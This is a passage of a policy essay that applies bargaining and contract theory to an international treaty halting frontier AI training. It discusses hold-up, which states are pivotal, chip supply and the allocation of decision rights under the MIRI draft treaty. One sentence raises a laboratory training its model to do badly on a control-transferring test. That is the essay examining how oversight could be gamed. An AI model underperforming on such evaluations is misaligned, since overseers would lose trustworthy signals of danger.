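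| A loses three times as fast as B | 1/4 | 6.25 | 50 | 37.5 | 43.75 |

B gets less by taking three quarters of the value than it did by taking half, because A expected to lose three quarters and prepared less. B would gain by promising, when the treaty is signed, never to take more than half, if A could rely on that promise. But B would be tempted to break it once the crisis came.

The figure of a quarter depends on how delay hurts each side. Binmore and colleagues also report the case in which each side loses a fixed amount per round instead of a percentage. The side that loses less then gets everything, or nearly everything, even if the difference is small. In a third case they describe, delay hurts mainly because an outside event might end the talks for both sides, and the bargaining powers become almost equal. Talks over a halt could carry this risk, since a dangerous model might appear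 before the deal was done and A might then see no point in paying B. A's share would then be closer to a half.

Real bargainers also care about fairness. In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, players faced unequal costs of delay. Learning and fairness affected the outcome as well as calculation, and players were inclined to refuse unfair offers. A government might also refuse if B demanded three quarters, and training would then continue while both sides reconsidered.

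### Why the most frightened state bargains worst

Fear raises the price of B's consent by making the halt worth more to A and by making A lose more from delay. Suppose A has invested 25 and expects a halt worth 100, for which it would pay B 50. A test result then convinces A that the danger is twice as great, so the halt is now worth 200 to it. With an equal split, the price rises to 100. If the news also makes A lose from delay three times as fast as B, A pays 150 and keeps only a quarter of the value, which is 50 before subtracting its investment. A expected to keep the same amount before the bad news, so B has taken the entire increase in the halt's value.

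Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, compares an impatient bargainer to someone who has been out of work for a long time and will accept almost any wage. He also considers what a side gains while the talks continue, which he calls its inside option. For example, a seller who enjoys living in their house is in less of a hurry to sell it. In a halt negotiation, B's laboratories could keep training until the two sides reached a deal, and if they were behind, every extra week would help them catch up. The effect would be stronger if A had already told its own laboratories to stop as a gesture of good faith.

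A frightened government (A) has a reason to hide its alarm from the state it needs (B), but not necessarily its evidence. If A shows B a test result that frightens B too, B becomes more eager to settle and A's bargaining position improves. If the result frightens only A, sharing it shows B that B can ask for more. A has to guess how B will react before sharing anything, so it might withhold evidence that other governments badly need.

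### Waiting as proof of patience

Each player in Rubinstein's model knows how much the other loses by waiting. When each round of delay shrinks the gains by a fixed percentage, they agree on the first offer, though the terms may be very unequal. Real governments would not know how frightened the other side was or how close its laboratories were to a dangerous model. Every government would want the others to think it could wait, so merely saying so would not convince them. As Muthoo explains, one way to make the claim believable is to hold out despite the losses from delay.

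Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models bargaining as a contest of endurance. Two states prefer either of two agreements to none, but each has a different favourite. Each holds out for its favourite until one gives in, and both suffer losses from the delay. In one version, each state knows its own loss from delay, which is between 1 and 2, but not the other's. A state with a loss of 1.1 plans to hold out about four times as long as a state with a loss of 1.5. Holding out for a long time is therefore evidence that a state's loss from delay is low, while giving in early reveals that it is high.

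In a trade dispute, such a wait postpones the benefits of trade, but in a halt decision, training continues during the wait unless a default outcome stops it. States that hold out to prove their patience therefore use up the time that the treaty was supposed to save. At the recent pace, the length of task that models can finish alone would grow by more than a quarter during a six-week standoff.

Better information would not remove every cause of delay. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) modeled a negotiation in which the two sides play a separate game against each other in each period until they agree. They found that delay was possible even between rational players who knew everything about each other. Laboratories that kept competing during the talks would be playing a game of this kind.

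Politicians can also make waiting more likely by limiting their own freedom to concede. Muthoo describes governments that stir up public opinion before a negotiation so that backing down would hurt them politically. The tactic works if backing down would do enough political damage and the other government has not done the same. If both have done it and their demands conflict, they may not reach an agreement. For example, a president who had promised voters never to accept a threshold below 10²⁵ FLOP would be in a strong position against a counterpart who had promised nothing, but would struggle to reach an agreement with one who had promised never to accept a threshold above 10²⁴ FLOP.

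Fearon's model also predicts that states will hold out longer for better terms when they expect to live with them for decades, and settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time. That is a reason to make the first decision in a crisis temporary, such as a threshold that applies for 60 days. The parties would still have to bargain over what came next, but they could do it with training stopped.

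### Climate treaties that leave terms for later

Economists have studied the same problem in climate treaties, where governments have repeatedly left hard terms for later talks. *Climate Contracts* (Harstad 2012) models countries that emit greenhouse gases, invest in technology and sign agreements that cover only emissions. In the model, the countries invest too little if the agreement is short or close to expiry.

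Harstad (2024) explains the mechanism with a simpler model in *On International Cooperation*. The countries are identical, and each one's energy use equals its emissions plus the renewable energy it can produce. A treaty can limit emissions, and Harstad assumes that countries obey the limits. It cannot cover investment in renewables, because outsiders would find that too hard to verify. Under a short-term agreement, countries decide how much renewable capacity to build, then negotiate emission limits.

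The bargaining then gives every country the same energy use, whatever it has built. If they settle on 8 units each, a country that can produce 5 units of renewable energy receives an emission allowance of 3, while one that can produce only 1 receives 7. The country that built more has made the treaty easier for everyone but gets a stricter limit. Countries expect this, so they build less. They also build less because they expect the treaty to reduce the damage from climate change, which makes their own renewables less urgent.

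Investment can therefore fall below what countries would have chosen with no treaty in prospect. In some cases the lost investment does more harm than the emission limits do good, and every country ends up worse off than if they had never negotiated. Harstad finds this more likely when there are many countries and the equipment lasts a long time. Countries cannot avoid the problem by promising not to negotiate, because once they have built the equipment they all gain from a deal. As evidence that such bargaining happens, Harstad cites a 2008 *New York Times* report in which leaders of countries that wanted concessions said Denmark and similar nations had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy. That fits the theory, though it is only one newspaper report.

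Harstad's main remedy is to fix the limits early enough for countries to invest afterwards. A country with a fixed allowance has good reason to build more renewable energy because it can use all the extra energy itself. The problem returns as the agreement nears its end, so the limits for the final years should be tighter to compensate. Very long agreements have the same drawback as a fixed training threshold, since nobody knows what the right limits will be in several decades.

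In the two-state model only A invested, and B held it up, but Harstad shows that equals can hold one another up. The other parties to a halt treaty might expect a government that had registered all its chips to accept the strictest inspections, since it could comply so easily. The comparison with renewables is imperfect, because renewables mainly make it easier for the builder to comply, whereas good inspectors make the halt more valuable to everyone who fears the danger.

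Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, add that a state can use the time before the talks to make itself harder to satisfy. In their main model, two regions each set their own environmental policy in the first period. In the second, they negotiate emissions, can pay each other, and divide the gains according to their bargaining power. A lax early policy makes it more expensive for a region to cut its pollution later.

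A region with a lot of bargaining power has a reason to be lax. Being lax means it would pollute more if the talks failed, so the other region would suffer more from failure and will concede more to avoid it. Beccherle and Tirole call this brinkmanship. A weak region can be lax for a different reason. What it gets from the negotiation depends mostly on how well it would do without a deal, so it prepares for failure, when it would pollute freely and have less use for clean equipment. If damage rises faster and faster as pollution accumulates, a region has a further reason to be lax, because committing itself to high emissions pushes the other to cut its own.

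Because of these incentives, emissions after the agreement are always higher than if the regions had agreed at the start. Beccherle and Tirole show that they can also be higher than if the regions had never negotiated, though not always. In one special case, brinkmanship and the weak region's incentive to prepare for failure cancel out, and negotiating late is still better than not negotiating at all.

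Brinkmanship would be worrying in a halt treaty. Suppose the halt is worth 100 to A, and that B can spend 10 on new data centres that would make unrestricted training more dangerous. The data centres would leave A another 40 worse off without a halt, so the halt would then be worth 140 to A. If the two states split that value equally, B receives 70 instead of 50 and gains 10 after paying for the data centres, while A ends up 20 worse off. A would find it hard to tell whether B built them to gain bargaining power, because B might well have built them for commercial reasons anyway.

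Beccherle and Tirole recommend that countries unable to agree on an ambitious treaty at least limit the permits that companies can save or buy now to cover future emissions. Such permits make a later cut more expensive for the government because companies already hold rights to future emissions. A government that promised its laboratories full compensation for any halt would similarly make a halt more expensive. States that could not yet agree on a threshold might still agree not to promise such compensation.

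### Whether a shared danger removes the motive to bargain

The models so far may seem to leave out what is special about AI. If an uncontrolled model could kill people everywhere, B's own people would be at risk too, and B would be reckless to haggle over a threshold while the danger grew.

This objection is right if B fears the danger about as much as A does and thinks it is about as imminent. Suppose the halt is worth 100 to A and 60 to B. An equal split of the combined 160 gives each of them 80, so A pays B only 20. If the halt is worth 100 to each, A pays nothing. A frightened B also loses from delay. If B lost three times as fast as A, A would have the stronger bargaining position and could ask B for a payment.

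Even then, A may prepare too little. Suppose both states value the halt at 20√*x*, so that A's inspectors protect B as much as A. With an equal split, A pays nothing because the states share the same fear, but it invests only 100 because it has no reason to spend money for B's benefit. The efficient investment is now 400, since each unit helps both states. The states would have to agree on contributions before the crisis.

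The objection fails if B believes in the danger but thinks it is further away than A does. Suppose the halt is worth 100 to each state, and A loses from delay three times as fast because it expects a disaster within months. A then gets a quarter of the combined 200, so it has to pay B 50 for a halt that B wants just as much. The objection also fails if B expects its own laboratories to control the dangerous model, or regards A's warnings as an attempt to slow a competitor. Public statements like Xi's and Trump's in Shenzhen are partly bargaining moves, so they are poor evidence of how frightened either government is.

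Two equally frightened governments can also disagree about the terms of a halt. One may want a threshold that spares its smaller laboratories, and the other an inspectorate on its own territory. Fearon gives an example in which winning the argument is worth 20% more than losing it, and both states discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium of the model, they reach agreement within a year only about 63% of the time, and the average wait is one year. The more the states lose by going without agreement, relative to what they are arguing about, the shorter the wait. If both lost 20 times as much, the average wait in that equilibrium would be about 18 days, which could still be long enough to complete a training run that was nearly finished when the crisis began.

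## Which states a halt cannot do without

A state can demand major concessions for its cooperation only if the others would struggle to manage without it. The test is how much less the halt would be worth without that state's cooperation, and how quickly the others could replace what it supplies.

A state is pivotal if its refusal to cooperate would remove more than half of the halt's total value. The share lost is *d* × *r* ÷ *T*, where *d* is the fraction of monthly value lost, *r* is the number of months the others need to find a replacement (up to *T*), and *T* is the length of the halt in months. In an illustrative case, one government refuses to admit inspectors during a 24-month halt, and the others need six months to make up for the missing inspections with satellites and informants. If the halt loses 40% of its value in each of those months, the refusal removes 0.4 × 6 ÷ 24, or 10%,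 of the total value, so this government is useful but not pivotal.

The formula understates the loss if somebody finishes training a dangerous model during the gap, because the remaining months of the halt may then be worth nothing.

### Power that comes from controlling an asset

Some states matter only because of something they control. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, illustrate this with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon on a luxury yacht. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else. The skipper is easy to replace, and has bargaining power only if he owns the yacht. If he does, the chef needs agreement from both of the others and expects only 80, a third of the 240, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains with the tycoon alone, expects 120 and learns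 it.

In Hart and Moore's terms, an asset is essential to a person if that person's investment adds nothing unless their group controls the asset. The yacht is essential to the chef in this sense. The tycoon is indispensable because the chef's skill is worthless without the tycoon. The skipper is dispensable because the others could hire someone else.

Inspectors' training is mostly wasted if they don't know where the chips are, so a chip register is close to an essential asset for them. A government that matters only because it holds the register would lose its bargaining power if the inspectorate had a copy. A government that can order a leading laboratory to stop is harder to do without, because the treaty cannot transfer that power to anyone else.

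Hart and Moore also show that two assets that are useless apart, such as the yacht's hull and galley, should have the same owner, because otherwise people have to bargain with two owners to use either. Inspectors who have a list of chips but no right to enter the buildings that hold them face the same problem, so a treaty should secure both together.

### The United States and China

The United States is clearly pivotal. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China. It also estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Washington could therefore reach most of it through companies under its own law.

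A halt can fail because of a much smaller share of the world's computing power than China's 10%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so one per cent is 171,000. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains MIRI's draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that 16 H100s could do 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. At that speed, 171,000 of them could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week. A real training run would be less efficient, but even if it took a month, it would probably be over before diplomats could respond.

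China also has developers close to the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. They expect the next closest developer to take perhaps a couple of years if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. These rough 2025 estimates suggest that Chinese cooperation could make a halt last several times as long. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, finds that the two countries account for nearly all estimated frontier training computation.

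The United States or China could refuse to activate the halt, keep inspectors out or fail to enforce it against its own laboratories. Other states could not make up for any of these without sabotage or war. China's chip records may be especially hard to replace because outsiders know little about its chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese computing power as lower bounds. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips, about a third of China's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Beijing may not have a complete list of the smuggled chips either.

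### States that host data centres

If 1% of the world's chips is enough for a dangerous training run, any country with a few large data centres could undermine a halt. Even without a frontier developer of its own, it could rent chips to a laboratory that had to stop training at home. The Gulf states are the clearest example outside the two leading countries.

Figures for the Gulf are unreliable. Voronoi (2025) credits the United Arab Emirates with more than 23 million H100-equivalents and Saudi Arabia with over 7 million. Together these exceed Stanford's total for the whole world, so they must include unbuilt sites and are better evidence of the two states' ambitions than of their current computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have around 11% of the world's computing power in 2031. War could delay the Gulf's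 plans. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt AI investment in the region.

A Gulf government could refuse to admit inspectors or let a foreign tenant keep training. Other states could partly make up for the lack of inspections. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, and power consumption would show whether a site was busy. Other states would find it much harder to tell from outside whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one, which a halt would allow. Washington could threaten to stop supplying chips, but those already installed would keep working for years.

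A Gulf state could break a halt, but it would have trouble winning large concessions in return for its cooperation. The United States and China could jointly threaten it with sanctions. There are also several such states, so none could offer the other parties much by agreeing alone. A Gulf state's bargaining position would improve if the United States and China disagreed about how to respond.

### Starting a halt and keeping it going

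Chip suppliers have little power over whether a halt can start, because chips already in data centres work without their makers' cooperation. Suppliers matter more the longer the halt lasts. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's total grew at the same rate after a halt began, new chips would make up a fifth of it after three months, 60% after one year and 84% after two. A halt on training would probably reduce demand, so the real shares could be lower. Even inspectors who knew about every chip on the first day would lose track of a growing share of the total unless suppliers told them where new chips went.

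Four places dominate the supply:

- **Taiwan.** The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip. Scher and colleagues say most come from a manufacturing process that perhaps only two or three plants can run.
- **South Korea.** Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need, and the largest, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.
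- **The Netherlands.** ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips.
- **Japan.** Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and other machines that chip plants use.

Hart and Moore divide the gains using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds when the parties join in every possible order. Suppose a three-month halt is worth 90 if the United States and China take part, 96 if Taiwan joins them, and nothing if either the United States or China stays out. Taiwan gets a third of the extra 6, which is 2, and the United States and China get 47 each. Now suppose a three-year halt is still worth 90 without Taiwan but 300 with it. Taiwan gets a third of the extra 210, which is 70, and the other two get 115 each. Taiwan's share rises from about 2% to 23% only because the halt is longer.

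| State | What it could withhold | Could others replace it? | Power over the start | Power over a long halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Consent, access to most of the world's chips, export controls, enforcement | No | High | High |
| China | Consent, inspection access, chip records, enforcement | No | High | High |
| Taiwan | Production records, access to plants, limits on sales | Only over several years | Low | High |
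| South Korea | Memory records, limits on sales | Partly, through American producers | Low | Medium |
| Netherlands | Export controls on machines, records of where they are | Only over many years | Low | High |
| Japan | Export controls on chemicals and machines | Partly and slowly | Low | Medium |
| Gulf states | Inspection access, enforcement against tenants | Partly, through intelligence | Medium | Medium, and higher if they build what they plan |

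The ratings are judgements based on the figures above, and the medium ones are the least certain. A Chinese breakthrough in chipmaking would reduce the power of every supplier in the table.

Drafters can limit a supplier's power by letting the halt begin before states agree on rules for chip production. If the halt had to wait for Taiwan and the Netherlands to accept those rules, either could delay it, even though the halt would not need either of them at first.

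### Taiwan cannot easily sign

Taiwan matters a great deal to a long halt but is unlikely to be a party to the treaty. China claims the island as its territory and would almost certainly refuse to sign a treaty that included it as a separate state.

Scher and colleagues propose a workaround based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but has said several times that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Under the MIRI draft, Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI and open its plants to inspection.

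The precedent shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan without settling its legal status. But Taiwan never made most of the world's nuclear equipment, so other countries had less to lose if the arrangement failed. The draft's trade rules are another obstacle because they require parties, by default, to refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the treaty. The Netherlands would normally have to stop selling lithography machines to TSMC unless the declaration earned Taiwan the same treatment as a party.

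Treating Taiwan as a party would not be enough either. The draft requires the United States and China to approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between parties, so China could block machines bound for Taiwan. The two governments could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips, which would mostly limit TSMC, and Taiwan would have no vote. One remedy would be to approve a fixed number of replacement machines for Taiwan when the treaty is signed.

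Taiwan would probably want help with its security in return for cooperating. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the belief that Taiwan's chip industry is a "silicon shield" because a Chinese attack would be too disruptive to everyone, including China. American export controls may weaken the shield by giving China less to lose, and a production cap could weaken it further. China still has a lot at stake, though. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply as the United States.

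Washington has some influence over TSMC. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that the company depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. This influence could help get inspectors into TSMC's plants, but China might not trust an arrangement that relied on American pressure.

### How states already use control of supply

China has shown how a supplier can use this kind of power. It mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and refines more than 90% of them. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. In October it added more elements and extended its controls to foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

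After talks with Washington, Beijing suspended the October measures for a year. Washington in turn cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspended a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Each side made several concessions at once, so it is impossible to say how much Beijing gained from the rare-earth controls alone. Beijing also kept the April licences in force, so it gave up less than the word "suspension" may suggest.

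On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls, which was due to end the next day, to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that this preserved part of the earlier deal, and Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) adds that Beijing was still negotiating a broader trade agreement. Later that month, China also extended by two months its suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and antimony, some of which chipmakers use. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China kept its ban on sales to American military users.

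Short extensions preserve a supplier's bargaining power, because the other side has to return every few months to ask for another extension. A chip supplier could use the same tactic during a halt by sharing its production records for only 60 days at a time. To prevent this, the treaty could require a supplier to share records for as long as the halt lasts.

The United States has used its control of chip technology mainly to keep China behind. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that US rules restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and manufacturers such as TSMC. These rules have probably helped preserve a large American lead. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's chips has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Smuggling has made the controls less effective, and RAND also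 blames a failure of basic checks at TSMC in 2024.

The controls have also given China a reason to rely less on American chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), official exports to China paused after Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, and Huawei became the country's main source of AI computing power. The United States has since moved towards allowing sales of the more powerful H200. Exporters must show that the sales will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

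These two examples make it hard to assume that states would keep chips and minerals out of the bargaining, although neither involved a halt, and a government might behave differently if it feared a catastrophe. The September summit that produced the AI incident channel also dealt with trade, and CBS News reports that the two governments agreed to continue working through a Board of Trade. Either could easily ask for a concession on trade in return for one on AI.

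### How to need a state less

The methods below work best for states that resemble the skipper. They would do little if the United States or China refused to stop training. Hart and Moore find that if every party is indispensable to every asset, it makes no difference who controls the assets.

Inspectors can check duplicate sources of information against each other, such as two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI found this gap without special cooperation from either government and judged it consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It also makes two estimates of smuggling, one from evidence of chips leaving legitimate suppliers and one from evidence of their resale in China, and checks each against the other.

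But indirect evidence is imprecise. The low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly eight times the 171,000 in the example above. Intelligence agencies could narrow the range, but they might have to reveal how they obtained their information. The parties would also pay for two monitoring systems where one might have been enough.

The MIRI draft gives each party 120 days after the treaty enters into force to register its chip clusters, and requires an update at least every 90 days. In a standby treaty, governments should start registering clusters when they sign, because a crisis might not leave them 120 days. A neutral custodian could hold the records and release them to inspectors when the treaty is activated, without asking the depositing state again. That state could still refuse entry to the buildings, but it could no longer demand concessions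 for telling inspectors where they are.

If the world's computing power kept growing at its recent rate, a 90-day-old register would miss about a fifth of it. Frequent updates would help, but each would give the custodian more commercial and military secrets to protect. An attacker who stole the register would also know which buildings to target. A government could reduce that risk by depositing only a digital fingerprint of its records, which others could use later to check that nobody had altered them. But they could not read the records from the fingerprint, so the government could still withhold them in a crisis.

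The United States and China could begin a halt without waiting for every chip supplier and data-centre host, so fewer states could delay the start. Scher and colleagues take this approach and give the two countries control of the treaty's main council at first, partly because a small group can change the rules quickly. The Netherlands and South Korea could join later, when the halt began to depend on new chips.

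The drawback is that the founders would start without any promise from the others. Training could move to countries outside the group, and suppliers could wait until the founders badly needed them and then ask for more. The founders could reduce this risk by signing separate agreements on chip records with the main suppliers before any crisis, without giving those suppliers a veto over activation. But governments that had no say in the rules might resent them and enforce them less carefully.

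## Who decides what the treaty left open

A treaty that leaves a term open can still name who will settle it. If it names nobody, the parties have to agree among themselves, which gives a veto to every state whose participation the halt requires. The treaty could instead give the residual decision right to one state, a majority of states or a technical agency, and it could name different deciders for different terms.

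### Control for the state whose preparations matter most

Giving one side the residual right protects its investment at the expense of the other's. Grossman and Hart therefore conclude in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that one firm should buy another when gaining control would raise the productivity of the buyer's management by more than losing control would lower that of the acquired firm's management.

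The two-state model can illustrate this if both states prepare. State A's investment of *x* creates a value of 20√*x*, as before, and State B's investment of *y* creates 8√*y*. Suppose a state with the decision right can use what it has built without the other's consent, and so keeps all the value its investment creates, while a state that needs consent keeps only half.

| Who decides | A invests | B invests | Net gain to both |
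|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100 | 4 | 112 |
| B alone | 25 | 16 | 91 |
| Both must agree | 25 | 4 | 87 |

A should decide, because giving A sole control adds 25 to the net gain from A's preparations, while giving B sole control would add only 4 to the net gain from B's. The joint veto is the worst option because it protects neither side's investment. Hart and Moore similarly conclude that in firms it is usually inefficient for more than one party to have a veto over the same asset.

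In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart treats control rights like any other good: they are sometimes best held by one owner and sometimes best split among several. In a halt treaty, the inspectorate could choose which buildings to enter and each government could choose how to protect its military secrets there, without either needing the other's permission.

The theory is less helpful when the party that decides cannot carry out the decision. A could set a threshold for everyone, but only B can make B's laboratories obey it. Sole control is most valuable for decisions such as where to send inspectors or when to open the chip register, provided the parties have already agreed to the access.

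A state might also misuse control. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) note that in some extensions of the theory, taking assets away from a party improves its incentives, for example by discouraging it from fighting over the gains. A government that could rewrite the threshold might put its effort into defining training so as to exempt its own laboratories. This is a reason to give the decision to a body that has no laboratories.

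In 2002, Maija Halonen found an exception to the rule against joint vetoes. When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, they may behave well because they fear what will happen if trust breaks down. In the example above, two states that trusted each other to share fairly would invest 100 and 16, for a net gain of 116. If trust collapsed, the gain would fall by only 4 under A's sole control, but by 29 under a joint veto. The states therefore have more to lose by cheating under a joint veto, which makes it the best arrangement under some conditions.

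Her argument suits a threshold that the same two governments revise every few months. It is much weaker for a single decision in a crisis, especially if one government thinks the outcome will determine which country leads in AI, because that government would have little future cooperation to lose.

### Control that shifts with the evidence

A contract can shift control from one party to another as circumstances change. In 1992, Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton modelled an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money but also cares about things other than profit, such as keeping the company going. Sometimes the entrepreneur would make the better decision for both of them together, and sometimes the investor would. The best contract may leave the entrepreneur in charge after good news and transfer control to the investor after bad news. Ordinary debt works roughly like this, since creditors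 gain power when a company misses a payment.

In a halt treaty, governments could set the threshold by consensus in normal times and a technical body could take over after a warning. Suppose that the danger is real in 20% of the cases where somebody proposes a stricter threshold. Governments react too slowly to real danger, which causes a loss of 50. The technical body is too cautious when there is no danger, which causes a loss of 10. (These figures are illustrative.)

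- If governments always decide, the expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10.
- If the technical body always decides, it is 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- If a signal that is right 90% of the time determines who decides, it is 0.1 × (10 + 8) = 1.8.

The signal only has to be right more than about 56% of the time to beat the technical body's 8, but it also has to be hard to manipulate. A laboratory that knew which test would transfer control could train its model to do badly on it. If the technical body ran the test itself, governments might suspect it of finding danger to gain power.

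Formal control may also mean little without information. In 1997, Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who knows nothing about a proposal will often approve whatever a well-informed subordinate recommends, as long as their interests are close enough. If governments could check a proposed threshold quickly enough in only 20% of emergencies, the technical body would in effect decide the other 80%.

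In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates investigate less when they expect their superiors to overrule them. If governments hired more experts and checked more of a technical body's proposals, the body might expect a veto and test new training methods less thoroughly. Governments that wanted good advice might therefore do better to give the body the final say on narrow questions, such as how to count the FLOP in a training run.

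### Comparing five deciders

The ratings below are judgements, since no treaty has tested these arrangements on AI.

| Decider | Speed | Information | Exposure to hold-up | Acceptability to the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parties by consensus | Slow, and slower as more states join | Whatever governments choose to share | Very high, since every party has a veto | High, since each keeps a veto |
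| Qualified majority | Days, if the treaty sets a deadline for voting | Much the same, plus staff reports | Low from any one state, higher from blocs | Low, unless the majority must include both |
| Two-state council | Fast if they agree | Good, from their own agencies and laboratories | High from each of the two, low from others | High |
| Technical body | Hours or days | Good on whatever it can inspect | Low, though governments can squeeze its budget | Moderate for narrow or temporary decisions |
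| Arbitrator | Weeks or months | What the two sides submit | Low | Moderate for money, low for limits on training |

A majority vote makes most states replaceable, like the skipper in Hart and Moore's yacht example. Suppose a 15-member council needs eight votes for a stricter threshold and seven members already support it. Each of the other eight would lose 1 from the change. The supporters need only one of them, so they can make the eight compete and win a vote by offering compensation of little more than 1. An opponent could block the change only by keeping all eight from voting for it.

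This advantage disappears if the outvoted members can ignore the result. A council could outvote the United States, but it would still need the US government to stop American laboratories. Requiring both leading countries to be in the majority would solve that problem, but it would also restore their vetoes.

A technical body suits terms that need frequent revision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil whose parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. It also cites Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who think revisions may be necessary every couple of months. If training methods improved threefold a year, a threshold would be three times too loose after a year, but only about 20% too loose after two months.

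Domestic law offers some precedent for delegating this task. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for revising its reporting threshold, and California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have given a state agency a similar job. But a domestic agency answers to one government, which can replace the agency's head if it goes too far, whereas an international body would have to satisfy several governments.

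An arbitrator is better suited to disputes about money than to disputes about the threshold. A laboratory that had to stop training could wait several months for compensation while both sides presented their accounts. A dispute over the threshold would usually need a faster decision, and an arbitrator would have no special knowledge of which models were dangerous.

### How the MIRI draft divides control

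Article III of the MIRI draft creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate inspections and maintain the technical rules. The council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the technical body's Director-General. Other states may join its debates by invitation but have no vote. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the two countries.

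Either of the council's two members can block any proactive decision by the council and veto the technical body's decisions. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and normally proposes changes to the technical rules. But if inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, and the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless both council members approve it.

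This resembles Aghion and Bolton's shift of control, except that in their model both sides can see the signal that transfers control. Under Article III, the Director-General apparently judges whether the security risk is serious enough to justify the Director-General's own emergency power. A list of qualifying events, such as a specified test result, would leave less room for dispute but would not cover unlisted dangers.

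Article IV gives the two governments further control over individual training runs. It bans runs above a Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Any run between that and the Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Either inspector can refuse a run or demand changes to it, in any member state. The technical body can also order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour.

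Under Article XIV, the council can amend the treaty by consensus. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them, and its own amendments take effect without the other parties' consent. Even if 100 countries had joined, the council's two members could rewrite the obligations of all of them. Scher and colleagues write that major revisions need substantial support from the parties, but Article XIV requires only the council's agreement.

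The draft partly follows Grossman and Hart by giving the most control to the states that invest most. The two governments on the council pay for the coalition's regular budget, and each runs its own verification effort. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to both governments, which should make it harder for the Director-General to acquire real authority by withholding information. But the two governments hold vetoes over the same decisions, the arrangement that does worst in the simple version of the theory.

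### A stricter threshold from day 0 to day 31

Suppose somebody discovers a method that makes training ten times as efficient. On day 0, the Director-General divides both thresholds by ten, so the Strict Threshold falls to 10²³ FLOP and the Monitored Threshold to 10²¹. State A wants to keep the new limits, but State B wants the old ones back because its laboratories had planned runs that are now illegal. Either the United States or China could be State A.

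| Day | What happens under the draft | A's position | B's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The new limits take effect | Gets protection without asking B | Has to stop its laboratories before any talks |
| 1 to 30 | The limits stay in force, if no veto can end them early | Can gather evidence, but needs B's approval before the deadline | Loses from the stoppage, but gains from waiting |
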